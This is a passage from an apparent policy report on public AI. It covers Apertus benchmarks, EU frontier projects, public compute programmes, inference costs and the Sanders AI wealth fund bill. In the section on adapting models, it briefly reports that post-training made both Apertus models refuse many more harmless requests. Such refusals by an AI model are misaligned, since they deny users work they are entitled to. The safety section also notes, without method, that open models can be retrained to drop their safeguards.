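| Knowledge about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
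| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

Apertus 1.5 improved on its predecessor in every row of the table. It follows instructions almost as well as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, but is far behind them in mathematics, programming and science. It scores 32% on GPQA, a four-choice science test on which guessing would score 25%. Gemma even scores higher on knowledge of Switzerland. Both commercial models have less than half the parameters of the larger Apertus model, so they are cheaper to run.

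The gap to the frontier is even larger, because Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B are mid-sized models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, the company that adapted Apertus for Ticino, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. His colleague Damiano Binaghi finds that version 1.5 still lags behind other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself.

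Xu and colleagues consider languages the strongest point of Apertus. They write that the smaller model trails Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural ones. In their detailed results, however, the gap averages about six points across the 12 tests they list, and it is 15 points on Global-MMLU and 27 on a multilingual logic test.

### Money and method

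Commercial developers spend far more than public ones. Young AI companies raised $27 billion in 2023, thousands of times the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly grant of CHF 5 million, though the $27 billion was spread across many firms and products. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, asked more than 100 experts about Europe's position. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), they agreed that private investment drives frontier development worldwide and that Europe has neither the computing power nor the growth capital for it.

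Money is only part of the explanation. OLMo also comes from a non-profit that publishes its training data, and it beats Apertus at mathematics and programming with fewer than half the parameters. With thinking mode on, the larger Apertus model solved 28% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition. OLMo's reasoning models solved 80% with 32 billion parameters and 74% with only 7 billion. Full openness therefore cannot be the main reason Apertus is weak at mathematics. Its stricter rules on training data may be part of the reason, and the team added a thinking mode only in July 2026.

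### What download figures show

Tan and colleagues use download figures from Hugging Face to show that non-profit models also trail in adoption. Their monthly figures for January 2026 are 6 million for Llama, 170,000 for OLMo and 900,000 for Pythia, a family of research models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023. Downloads are evidently a poor measure of ability, since people downloaded Pythia five times as often as OLMo even though it is much weaker than OLMo 3. Pythia's developers built it for studying how language models learn, and an old model can still be good for that.

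The main exception to the pattern is LAION, a German non-profit that trains its models on public supercomputers, including JUWELS Booster in Jülich and Leonardo in Italy. Its CLAP model, which matches sounds with written descriptions, had 14 million downloads a month, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1-8B. Several versions of openCLIP, which does the same for images, each had one to two million. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that a non-profit using public supercomputers can match private companies.

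One of the paper's contributors works for LAION, but the figures are public, and CLAP and openCLIP are real successes. Both are components that programmers build into other software, such as image search, and that software may download them automatically every time somebody installs it. They are also much smaller than a modern chatbot's model, so a grant of public computing time was enough to make them competitive. The figures don't include closed models, because people use those through a company's service. Tan and colleagues concede that open models of any origin are far less widely adopted than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

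### A capstone model near the frontier

If public models trail because their makers divide scarce resources, governments could pool those resources to build one model close to the frontier. Universities, public services and smaller companies could then build on this model, which some advocates call a capstone model. Proposals for it are named after two European institutions.

"CERN for AI" refers to the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, a treaty organisation whose member states contribute according to their national income and share the machines. CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, is among those proposing an AI equivalent. "Airbus for AI" refers to the aircraft maker, which began as a government-backed alliance of national companies. Tan, who helped write one version of this proposal, envisages many national bodies working together on models, each organised as a public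 utility. A CERN for AI would mainly produce research, whereas an Airbus for AI would need to produce something that people choose over the American alternative.

Neither proposal has an agreed budget or list of members, and politicians use the names loosely. In a speech reported by EUbusiness, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the EU's planned AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". The gigafactories would be large computing centres where scientists and companies train their own models.

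The comparison with CERN and Airbus is also weaker than it looks, because a particle collider or an aircraft design stays useful for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Tan and colleagues answer doubts about slow public bureaucracies by citing GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, but none of these had to match a commercial rival that released a better version every few months.

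The EU has nevertheless begun two projects with similar aims. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition for computing time to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters. Cineca, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, says in its announcement *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) that the goal is models that outperform the current state of the art. The organisers planned to choose a single winner, which avoids the fragmentation of earlier European efforts. The winner is a group led by the Italian company Domyn, which has promised an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

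Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation are also members. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, the model is planned to have about 500 billion parameters, and the prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer network, for up to a year. The consortium expects to release the model in 2027.

EUROPA is ambitious. It would have seven times as many parameters as the larger Apertus. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would need seven times the computation, or roughly 43 million chip-hours on a machine like Alps, which is four times OpenEuroLLM's whole allocation. Developers of very large models usually reduce the computation by using only some of the parameters for each token, and EUROPA's developers may do the same. Domyn, which leads the consortium, has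 to scale up more than a hundredfold from its most recent release, Domyn Edge, which has 4 billion parameters. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says the obstacles are the need for more investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to use a European system.

The other project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched on 2 December 2026. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. It will be a non-profit laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will start work in the second quarter of 2027 with over €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners have committed €800 million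 over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). If that is part of the €1 billion, private partners are supplying most of the funds, and how much control they get will affect how public the laboratory is.

EFAI's computing time may matter more than its cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which software wrote and published without human review, puts the computing time at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI could repeat the main Apertus training run about 16 times a year, or keep more than 11,000 chips running day and night. It would still probably not produce a capstone language model soon, because its task, according to the same article, is to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

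That choice agrees with part of the advice the AI Office received. Its experts wanted Europe to start by making itself more attractive to private investors, and they saw more computing power and energy as the most urgent needs. Some also recommended funding a few risky projects, including alternatives to today's methods. A new method might let Europe overtake companies it cannot outspend, but most projects of this kind fail.

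EFAI resembles an earlier plan, the EU's Frontier AI Initiative. CFG, a Brussels think tank, expected France, Germany and the Commission to launch that initiative in early 2026 as the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. It warned that success would depend on a clear mission, good security, nimble governance, and leaders who understood both the technology and the politics. If EFAI is the result, it will start more than a year late. The AI Office's experts thought in 2026 that the next one or two years could be decisive. The Commission is also using the initiative's name for a 2027 research grant. According to the official grant description, CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, applicants should train another state-of-the-art model, so the EU may soon be dividing its computers between projects again.

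### Small models for particular jobs

Public developers could instead leave the frontier to companies and concentrate on languages and tasks where a modest model is good enough. The best evidence for this strategy comes from translation. Xu and colleagues had several models translate Swiss government texts in all 12 directions between German, French, Italian and English, and scored the translations automatically. Both the smaller Apertus model and Gemma 4 scored around 80, and Apertus was never more than 0.6 points behind, although Gemma is almost four times its size. EuroLLM, which does badly in the table above, beat Gemma in four directions and tied in two. A human reader might notice differences that the automatic scoring misses, but on these results a canton would gain little by switching to the stronger general model.

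Small models are also cheaper to replace. A project aiming at the frontier must keep paying for larger training runs to stay there, while a team maintaining a good translator for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, needs to update it only when users would notice the improvement. OpenEuroLLM, whose site lists models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, is somewhere between the two strategies.

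The disadvantage is that companies would keep the general assistants that people use for most things. For programmers, Tan and colleagues write, the cheapest way to use the best coding models is often a subscription that works only inside the company's own software, which records their instructions, corrections and reasons for rejecting an answer. Connecting open alternatives to the same models can cost several times as much. Volunteers who write free software therefore give the company valuable training material that no public model is trained on.

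Specialisation can also become an excuse for buying a weak product. If a small public model translates as well as a commercial one, a public body can choose it for its privacy or openness without giving up quality. But if it writes worse code, staff will probably use the commercial tool anyway, perhaps without permission. The AI Office's experts called models behind the frontier an imperfect substitute for those at it. How imperfect depends on the job. Beyond some point, a more capable model won't improve a letter to a taxpayer, but someone defending a hospital's computers may need a model at least as good as the attacker's.

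### The argument that the market already provides this

Opponents can fairly ask why taxpayers should fund either strategy when OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek already offer advanced models for little or nothing. Tan and colleagues take the objection seriously, and the test results above strengthen it, because a city that downloads Qwen3.5 gets a better general model than Apertus or EuroLLM without paying for any training.

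Tan and colleagues reply that companies can change their minds. They cite Llama's revocable licence, the end of free access to Qwen Code, and a report that Llama 4 will be the last Llama model because Meta is turning to closed models. The widely downloaded Llama 3.1-8B may therefore belong to a family that Meta will stop developing.

Companies can stop releasing free models, as Meta is doing, so users can't rely on them for upgrades, although existing copies keep working. Other companies may fill the gap, as Alibaba and Google have done. Public projects are no more certain to continue. For example, the Swiss funding for Apertus runs only to 2028.

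The argument for a public alternative is stronger for events that could affect many suppliers at once, such as an export ban. European officials are already planning for this. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes a July 2026 action plan that responds to fears that the EU's access to frontier models depends entirely on foreign powers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* says the Commission wants "contingency measures" in case a company or another country withdraws access to models used for cybersecurity. A public model could be one such measure if it were good enough, but Apertus is not good enough for that purpose. The AI Office's experts also suggested that Europe bargain for access using its large market, regulatory power and strong position in parts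 of the AI supply chain, which would cost less than building a rival.

Even the distribution of open models depends on companies. Most developers publish them on Hugging Face, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how the site's users respond to EU law, cites an Nvidia blog post from the same year titled "NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face". Public institutions could keep copies of important models on their own servers for a tiny fraction of what it costs to train one.

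### Adapting someone else's model

A public body could also take the strongest open-weight model available and train it further, as AI Singapore has done. Results from Apertus 1.5 suggest that post-training can greatly change how a model answers. Xu and colleagues measured how well their models' answers agreed with the Apertus Charter. Between the first round of post-training and the final version, the smaller model's score rose from 33% to 67% and the larger one's from 42% to 72%. A government could write its own charter and train Qwen or Gemma to follow it. It would have to check for side effects, because the same process made both Apertus models refuse many more harmless requests.

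The government could not change how the original developer built the model. It would not know which books, websites or medical forums the training data included, so it could not honour a publisher's objection or tell a citizen whether their posts were there. Tan and colleagues point out that developers settle many safety questions when they select data and pretrain the model, before anyone outside the company sees the parameters. Later training can suppress unwanted behaviour that testers find, but it offers no assurance about behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

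The government would also have no say in the next version. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, officials could keep using an ageing one or adapt another company's and repeat their tests. Terms of use can also restrict adaptation. OpenAI, for instance, forbids customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, which removes a convenient source of training examples.

A fully open model avoids some of these problems. Officials could adapt OLMo, which is better than Apertus at mathematics and programming, and still inspect its training data. They would depend on the Allen Institute for the next version, but they would still have the training recipe if the institute stopped releasing models. Complete independence is hard to achieve. Even Xu and colleagues used Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade some of their models' answers.

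Adapting an existing model is probably the better choice for a government that mainly wants a capable tool in its own language. Training from scratch makes more sense where the law or public trust requires an account of the training data, or where a country wants to keep people who know how to do it. A few projects that train from scratch could supply models for all the others to adapt.

### Openness against safety

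Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published, which is both an attraction of open models and their main danger. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or correct a fault for everyone at once. The publisher of an open model can only offer a safer version and hope that people switch. Those who want to do harm won't switch, and they can also train the model to ignore its safeguards.

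The danger of publishing a model depends on how it compares with those already available. Apertus adds little danger because anyone can download a more capable model from Google or Alibaba. Its team still tested it by hand before release for help with weapons, hacking and disinformation, among other things. Publishing a public model at the frontier, however, might give everyone an ability that only a few companies had controlled. The case for publishing a capstone model immediately therefore weakens as the model becomes more capable.

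Supporters of openness reasonably answer that secrecy has risks too. Outside researchers can examine a fully open model for faults that its developer missed or chose not to disclose, whereas those testing a closed model often can't tell whether they have the same version as the public. But Tan and colleagues admit that open models are frequently less safe than closed ones. Many are research projects, and volunteers and underfunded organisations can rarely sustain the testing and monitoring that a widely used service needs.

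A public body could give researchers that kind of access without publishing the parameters. Tan and colleagues describe a scale of audits from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Level 1 is limited outside testing, roughly today's practice, and level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. They think public AI could make level 3 or 4 normal by guaranteeing auditors access, keeping every version of a model, and separating the people who run the computers from the people whose model is being tested. Citizens could use the model through a public service, and the public body could publish the parameters once equally capable models were freely available elsewhere.

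Keeping a public model only on government servers would sacrifice some of what makes public AI appealing. The government could switch the model off, and other countries would have no more right to it than they now have to an American one. The EU has instead promised that EUROPA will be both openly available and at the forefront of AI. The promise of openness will be easy to keep if the model falls short of the frontier, but if it succeeds, somebody will have to judge whether it is safe to release. The Commission's deadline for setting standards for independent evaluators of frontier models is 2027, the year EUROPA is due.

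## Who gets to use publicly owned computers?

Public compute is computing power that a public body owns or pays for and allocates by its own rules instead of selling it to the highest bidder. Apertus, ALIA and EUROPA depend on it, as do scientists who study fusion or new drugs. Citizens can rarely apply for computing time themselves, so they benefit mainly from what successful applicants do with it.

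### Owning, sharing and renting

A government can buy a supercomputer and have a public research centre run it, as with Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The government decides who may use the machine and can interrupt their work if it urgently needs the capacity. It also bears the costs, including the cost of being left with older chips when better ones come out.

In a public-private partnership, companies provide part of the money or equipment and expect some control in return. Industry-led consortia will build and run the EU's planned gigafactories, while governments sign long contracts for a share of the computing time. These governments can negotiate price and priority, but they can't decide how the rest of the computing time is used.

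The other method is to subsidise time on private clouds, as India does. This is quick because cloud companies already have chips or can buy them faster than a ministry can. The state also never has to dispose of old hardware. But it acquires no hardware either, and when the subsidy ends, the company can rent its chips to someone else.

Ownership would also matter if the United States stopped exporting chips. A European supercomputer would keep working, though its owner would struggle to replace it. A government that rented computers from an American cloud company could lose access immediately.

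### The main programmes

The table measures capacity in H100s where it can. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that planners still use as a unit.

| Programme | Who owns or runs the machines | Capacity | Public money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC and its AI factories | The EU and member states, through public centres | 12 supercomputers; JUPITER in Germany equals about 24,000 H100s | €1.5 billion for the first seven AI factories | Running and growing |
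| EU gigafactories | Consortia led by industry | At least 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents each, once complete | €1 billion from the EU at first, at least matched by states | Bidding |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Federal centres, universities and companies | About 5,000 H100s, by one estimate | $35 million for an operations centre | Running, without a permanent legal basis |
| CalCompute (California) | The state, if built | Undecided | None by May 2026 | On paper |
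| AI Research Resource (UK) | Universities, with state funding | Isambard-AI and Dawn, with more to come | £250 million at first, over £1 billion pledged | Running and growing |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | 38,231 chips of various types | ₹104 billion approved, for more than compute | Running |

EuroHPC's AI factories combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 of them, along with 13 smaller "antennas". The EU paid half the cost of the first seven, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. Small companies and start-ups use them for free. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists a "Playground" for beginners, a "Fast Lane" for projects of up to 50,000 chip-hours and a separate route for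 larger projects. The manufacturer is sometimes publicly owned too. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reports that the contract to build Finland's next supercomputer went to Bull, which the French government had recently renationalised.

The gigafactories would be much larger. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), four medium-sized sites must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, while three large ones must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. EuroHPC expects each to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU will contribute at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and will pay it over about five years as a customer buying time on the machines.

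The public contribution buys a modest share of a site's computing time. For a large site, the EU and its member states must together commit at least €400 million in the first phase. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, that minimum would pay for 200 million chip-hours, or 40 million a year for five years. The site's first 40,000 chips could supply 350 million a year, so public users would get about a ninth of the capacity and the consortium could sell the rest. If a public project needed much of the machine at once to train a large model, the consortium would only have to give it priority on a "best-efforts basis".

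Most of the money is also uncertain. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase, and up to €4 billion more depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* records 76 expressions of interest in 2025, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, but governments have found it harder to commit national money. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium-sized ones to February 2027 so that governments could finish budgeting for their share.

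The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computers, data and models that federal agencies, universities and companies make available, rather than relying on one big machine. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and counts more than 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to coordinate the resource. The grant pays for a portal, training and user support, so the amount of computing still depends on what the partners offer. Congress has not given the resource permanent legal status, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

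California's plan is closer to full public ownership. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a 2025 law better known for its rules on AI companies, provides for a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably at the University of California, but provides no money. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the consortium's 14 members cannot take their seats until the legislature provides funding, which it had not done as of May 2026. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. New York is further ahead with Empire AI, a $400 million computing consortium of universities.

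Britain's AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, the government wants to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. The biggest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer, whose first part should open in early 2028. The government is also trying the Indian method on a small scale. Under the *Cloud access call* (2026), it planned to give about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each to spend with approved cloud providers.

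India's chips are in the data centres of private companies, which bid to supply them at fixed prices. Ministers usually quote a price of about ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. A comparison of official claims with tender tables and parliamentary answers on the blog veda.ng found that this price applies to some of the weaker chips. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153 an hour on demand, or about ₹134 for customers who booked it for a month. By February 2026 the agency in charge had received only 3.9% of the mission's approved budget.

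### From application to award

Britain publishes its allocation rules in unusual detail. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered about 8 million chip-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, in awards of between 50,000 and 1.4 million. That total could have supported about 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

To lead the project, the applicant needed a post at lecturer level or above. Her proposal had to fit one of the government's scientific priorities, which include materials, fusion and medical research, and explain why the work was impossible without the computer. She also had to show that she had used AI chips before. That requirement keeps beginners from wasting computing time, but it favours people who already have access to chips.

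Applications closed on 17 July. Officials at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, checked that each one was eligible, and then the applicants reviewed one another's proposals. The scientist would have received up to five rival proposals to score, and her own would have been rejected automatically if she had missed the deadline for scoring them. To stop applicants from marking down competitors, the organisers assigned proposals so that no reviewer's scores could affect the ranking of their own bid.

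The organisers then sorted the applications into three tiers. Proposals in the top tier had first claim on the computing time, and those in the middle tier shared what was left, with a partial lottery where there was not enough. Reviewers can seldom tell the 20th-best proposal from the 25th, so drawing lots saves the effort of trying to rank them. UKRI and the science ministry made the final decision.

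Successful applicants could start from 24 August, little more than five weeks after the deadline. They would get computing time but no money for salaries, and the government could pause their projects for an urgent national need. Companies had to contribute their own money. In a feasibility study, for example, the computing time could make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs, so a company that received time worth £350,000 had to spend at least £150,000 itself.

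### Who gets time

The British government sets aside time on its computers for several groups before open competition begins. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* reserves 6 million chip-hours for one group of research fellows, enough for 12 people to get 500,000 each. Start-ups that receive investment from the government's Sovereign AI fund can get up to a million chip-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

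UK start-ups alone have requested more computing time than the country's largest machine could supply in a year. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million chip-hours. That machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 chips and could provide at most 48 million chip-hours a year, even if nobody else used it. Applicants may ask for more than they need when the time is free, so the true shortage is probably smaller. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' allowance, which leaves less for universities unless total capacity grows as fast.

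An earlier European competition was just as crowded, with 94 proposals. LUMI, the Finnish supercomputing centre, reports that four start-ups won a total of 8 million chip-hours. In the United States, NAIRR connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, though the UC CalCompute Coalition estimates that its capacity is only about a fifth of JUPITER's. The coalition, which has an interest in saying so, calls that insufficient for national needs.

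The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's news office, says that 12 developers won support for building AI models out of more than 500 proposals. Yet users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 chips that providers had committed, or 22%, according to a press report cited by veda.ng. Government bodies account for 78 of the 190 approved projects, and start-ups and small businesses for 46, according to a minister's figures in New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

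Eligibility rules explain some of the gap, as the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warned in 2025. Price may explain more of it. Most users pay about 60% of the cost, and a researcher with no budget cannot afford even a heavily discounted chip. Executives and researchers who spoke to Business Standard (2026) doubted that cheap chips alone would help India catch up in AI. India charges for computing time and has spare chips, whereas the British and European programmes offer time for free and need committees to ration it.

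### How much computing a public service would need

A completed large gigafactory would have at least 100,000 chips. Running all year, 100,000 chips could supply 876 million chip-hours (100,000 × 8,760), though repairs and gaps between jobs would reduce this. The main training run of the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, so the full 876 million would be enough to repeat it about 146 times.

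The computing needed to serve a population is harder to estimate. *With love, from Switzerland* (Public AI, 2025) reports that the non-profit behind the Public AI Inference Utility lined up 115,000 chip-hours for the month Apertus came out. It describes this as roughly what a city the size of Geneva uses for consumer AI. Geneva has about 200,000 people, so this works out at 6.9 chip-hours per person per year. At that rate, the gigafactory could serve about 127 million people. Serving Switzerland's 9 million would take 62 million chip-hours a year, ten times as many as training Apertus.

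A different method gives a much lower figure. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes a plan for 24 chips in Zurich to serve about 2,500 people at once. If 1% of the Swiss population used the service at the busiest time of day, it would need 864 such chips, or 7.6 million chip-hours a year. The chips that trained Apertus are newer, so they would need fewer hours to do the same work. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight because they rest on different guesses about how much people use a chatbot. A model that reasons at length before answering would raise both.

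The same plan allows a rough estimate of cost. Amazon's cloud division provided about $124,000 in credits to run the 24 chips for three months, or about $2.36 per chip-hour. At that rate, the chips alone for a national service in Switzerland would cost between $18 million and $147 million a year. Even the lower figure is well over twice the Swiss AI Initiative's yearly grant of CHF 5 million.

### Why running models gets less attention

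Supercomputing centres are better suited to training AI models than to running chatbots. A researcher submits a job, waits in a queue, and gets the results hours or days later. A chatbot has to answer within seconds at any hour, so it needs spare capacity for busy periods and engineers on call. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) points out that national centres are not set up to run such a service.

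Funding rules also make it harder to run a service on these computers. A British award lasts six or twelve months, which is long enough for an experiment but not for a service that people rely on. In India, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays the full computing cost of building a general-purpose model but only 40% of the cost of running one.

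The Inference Utility tries to fill this gap. Users type into a chat page built from open-source software, and a routing program sends each request to whichever partner's computers have room. In September 2025 the service drew on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Donors have included public centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia, but Amazon Web Services led the group at the launch, together with smaller cloud companies such as Exoscale and CUDO Compute. CUDO Compute's *Scaling sovereign inference for national AI initiatives* describes a pilot on one eight-chip server in Norway, which the company says could serve tens of thousands of users over the launch period.

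Amazon's donated credits lasted much longer than planned because the engineers grouped requests efficiently and sent some traffic elsewhere. When the credits ended in November 2025, Public AI began moving smaller models to same-region ordinary Intel processors, which are cheaper than AI chips. This works for models of around 8 billion parameters, such as the smaller Apertus, but the larger Apertus still needs AI chips.

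Public AI hopes that governments and institutions will eventually provide steady funding. Until then it relies on donated time and advertising subsidies, and it has planned paid tiers for heavier users. It does not use people's conversations for training by default, and it promises to be open about its funding and its choice of models. But donors can stop giving, and users have no claim on anyone if the service disappears. The service has also depended on one of the largest technology companies, although it set out to reduce people's dependence on such companies.

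Governments have begun to pay for inference. Ready-made AI services will make up 40% to 50% of the computing time that public bodies first buy from the gigafactories. These services include models that a town hall or small company can use without its own AI specialists. Britain's £750 million machine will include chips designed for inference, according to the science ministry's notice, *Expression of Interest* (DSIT, 2026). That machine is for researchers, and neither project would give citizens a public chatbot.

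### Does the money end up with technology companies?

Critics see much of this spending as a subsidy for companies that are already rich. While the US government was still planning NAIRR, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, warned that a public programme that buys computing time from the big cloud companies would strengthen their hold on research. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, an article by the British campaign group Privacy International, compares the rush of public money into AI with past subsidies for oil, coal and tobacco, which often harmed the citizens who paid for them.

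The programmes' own terms give the critics better evidence than the oil analogy does. India's subsidies go to the companies that own the chips. NAIRR's corporate partners get to introduce thousands of students and researchers to their products. In Europe, the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says that, as part of the follow-up to a trade deal, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the consortia can get hardware.

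Buying from a company isn't the same as subsidising it. A hospital that buys a scanner enriches the manufacturer, but few people mind if the price is fair and patients get scanned. The complaint that public money subsidises companies is stronger where the public pays and the company keeps the asset, as in India and the gigafactories, than where the state ends up owning a supercomputer.

Supporters reply that governments can attach conditions to the money. The winners of the European start-up competition had to publish either their models, under a non-commercial licence, or their research findings. India has reportedly gone further with Sarvam, a start-up training a national model on 4,096 H100s. The government would cover 40% of the bill, and its contribution could become a stake of 1% to 2% in the company. Britain plans to spend £150 million of its £750 million on new kinds of inference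 chip, which could help smaller manufacturers compete with Nvidia.

The gigafactory tender has the most elaborate conditions. A company or public body under European control must lead each consortium. A Public Governance Body must approve any major change in a site's ownership or purpose, and any access for foreign users who might threaten European security. Each site should be running European-controlled software within four years of opening.

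The tender's sovereignty rules have a large exception. Big cloud companies from outside Europe may rent part of a gigafactory and sell services from it, and the rules need not apply to those services, though the site must still screen their customers. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, had asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which such a provider held a dominant position. Its members compete with those providers, so it had an interest in excluding them. The tender partly meets the request by requiring a European leader, but a foreign company could still become a site's most important customer.

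The more a government pays, the stricter the conditions it can set. European officials need investment from a consortium that raises most of the money privately, and the consortium can walk away if the terms are too demanding. The British ministry is paying for the whole of its new supercomputer, so it can demand more. It will accept only a research organisation as the lead host and will keep the power to decide who uses the machine.

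## What would public shares in AI companies give the public?

A share in a company usually lets its owner collect money, through dividends or by selling the share, and vote on matters such as who sits on the board. A government mainly needs the money if it wants AI profits to reach citizens, and it needs the votes if it wants a say in how companies build AI. Citizens who owned part of OpenAI through a public fund would not get ChatGPT any cheaper as a result.

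Two deals from President Donald Trump's second term show that a government can separate income from control when it takes shares in a company. In 2025 the government converted grants for the chipmaker Intel into shares. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, put the stake at 10%. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake is close to a pure investment. In US Steel it holds a "golden share", a single share with special veto rights, obtained when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share pays no dividends, but it lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

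A golden share in an AI company could let officials block a move abroad or a sale to a foreign buyer. It would not reduce other shareholders' dividends, but it would also bring the public no money. The main American proposals for AI companies involve ordinary shares instead, and they differ enormously in size.

### What the Sanders bill would do

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). The bill would place half of every large American AI company in a public wealth fund, a government-run investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth because AI gets its value from books, songs, computer code and conversations that companies used without permission or payment.

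The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That would include Nvidia, the big cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger Apertus model would fall below the training threshold. Companies that also have other businesses would get 90 days to split off their AI business, which could not then share directors or run joint ventures with the other businesses. A search engine that answers questions with a language model would be hard to divide even with more time.

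Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 20 of them. The company must issue another 100 and give them to the fund, which then holds 100 of the 200 shares. The founder still has 20 shares, but they now amount to 10% of the company, down from 20%. The fund pays nothing for its shares, so the company has no more money than before, and each old share is worth about half as much. Economists call this dilution, and it costs the founder about as much as losing ten of the original 20 shares would.

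A press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls this a one-time tax, which is only partly true because whenever the company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must issue the same number to the fund. If the fund held 100 out of 200 shares and the company sold 10 new ones to an investor, the fund would get another 10 and hold 110 out of 220. A company that underpaid would owe the fund 60% instead of 50%.

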